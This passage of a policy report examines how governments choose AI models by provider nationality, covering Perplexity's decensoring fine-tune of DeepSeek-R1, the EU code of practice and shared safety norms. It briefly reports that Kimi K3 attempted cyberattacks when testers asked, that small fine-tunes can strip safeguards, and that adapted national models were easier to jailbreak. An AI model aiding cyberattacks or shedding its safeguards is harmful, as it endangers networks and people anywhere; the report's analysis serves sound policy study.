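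Moonshot may have acted partly to avoid trouble with governments. A week before the release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that look for software flaws. The US government was also accusing the company of using banned chips. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much either of these influenced its decision.

#### Removing censorship

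Fine-tuning can remove norms that buyers dislike as well as ones they want to keep. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on about 300 subjects that China censors, and published the retrained model. The company reported that the model answered these questions without losing its reasoning ability. As with other retraining, Perplexity could correct only the subjects it thought to include.

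### When nationality blocks a model

A government that rejects a model because of its provider's country will use something else for the same work. Researchers have measured some of the possible consequences, but nobody has measured the effect of blocking a model.

| What the government does instead | Measured | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a less guarded open model | Kimi K3 attempted cyberattacks when testers asked | That blocks cause the switch, and that it leads to more harm |
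| Builds a model with its own norms | Some national models from 2024 were easy to jailbreak | That newer ones have the same weakness |
| Relies on common rules | Leading companies signed the rules and published frameworks | That this makes their models safer |

#### A less guarded model

If a government that distrusts Washington replaces Claude or GPT with a Chinese open-weight model, it will usually get weaker refusals and no monitoring by the provider. How much this matters depends on what the government uses the model for. A tax office's staff are unlikely to ask for help with a cyberattack, so the office should care more about whether outsiders can hijack its AI agents. GLM-5.2 did fairly well when tested for resistance to hijacking.

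A government can also enforce limits from outside the model. Moonshot warns in its notes for Kimi K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that any organisation can learn to contain AI systems on its own machines without owning a frontier model, for example by restricting what an agent can access. They think regulators focus too much on how companies release models and too little on how customers use them.

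#### Home-made norms

A national programme can write rules that fit its country's laws, but it may not have the staff to make a model follow them. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for the Thai and Nordic models they tested, both built on Llama 3. In jailbreak tests, the adapted models were more vulnerable than the original Llama. The researchers suggest that national programmes put cultural fit first and underestimate the importance of safety.

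Mistral came last in the *AI Safety Index* despite having far more money and skilled staff than most national programmes, which suggests that these are not enough either. The reviewers criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI.

#### The EU's code of practice

Common rules would let a government ask the same things of every provider. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models to help companies comply with its AI Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to general-purpose models broadly, while its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable ones. Companies that sign the safety chapter must write a safety framework, assess four kinds of severe risk (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation), bring in outside evaluators in many cases, and report serious incidents.

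Much of the code began as voluntary practice at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the regulator was copying companies' norms. Once a norm is in the code, the company that invented it can no longer drop it quietly in Europe.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A company that does not sign the code must show another way that it complies. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, but no Chinese company. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

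Mistral signed the code but came last for safety in the index. This is limited evidence against the code, because the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, before the European Commission gained the power to fine companies under these rules in August.

The rules have two gaps that matter for governments. The AI Act does not cover military or national-security uses. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Fine-tuning on 100 examples uses a tiny fraction of that but can damage a model's safeguards.

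### One source of norms or several

Those who think exclusion weakens safety can point out that when a government stops using a careful developer's hosted model, it loses the developer's abuse monitoring and later safety improvements, and has less chance to influence the developer. Britain could help test Fable 5's safeguards before launch partly because it had a working relationship with Anthropic. The lost sales may also go to developers who spend less on safety. The loss of monitoring follows from how hosting works, but the effect on the market is conjecture, since price probably explains much more of the growth of Chinese open models than any government's ban.

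The opposing case is that a world with one source of norms depends on that source staying good. If every government used the same two or three American companies, their weakened pledges or a jailbreak that worked on their models would affect everyone. Governments with alternative suppliers and their own testers could notice a decline and switch. They could also give their citizens some say over what a public chatbot will discuss.

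Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different norms. Rules about politics, manners or religion mostly affect the people who use the model, so countries can set different rules without endangering each other. Help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can hurt people anywhere, and attackers will look for whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

If, as an illustration, each frontier developer has an independent 5 percent chance per year of releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 14 percent with three developers and 40 percent with ten. Shared rules for severe risks would lower each developer's chance, which matters more as the number of frontier developers grows.

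National models such as Apertus or SEA-LION add little to this danger because they are too far behind the frontier to help an attacker much. A government can therefore choose its own norms for such a model with little risk to its neighbours. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open model near the frontier, and its remaining hacking ability affects British and Brazilian networks whether or not either government uses the model.
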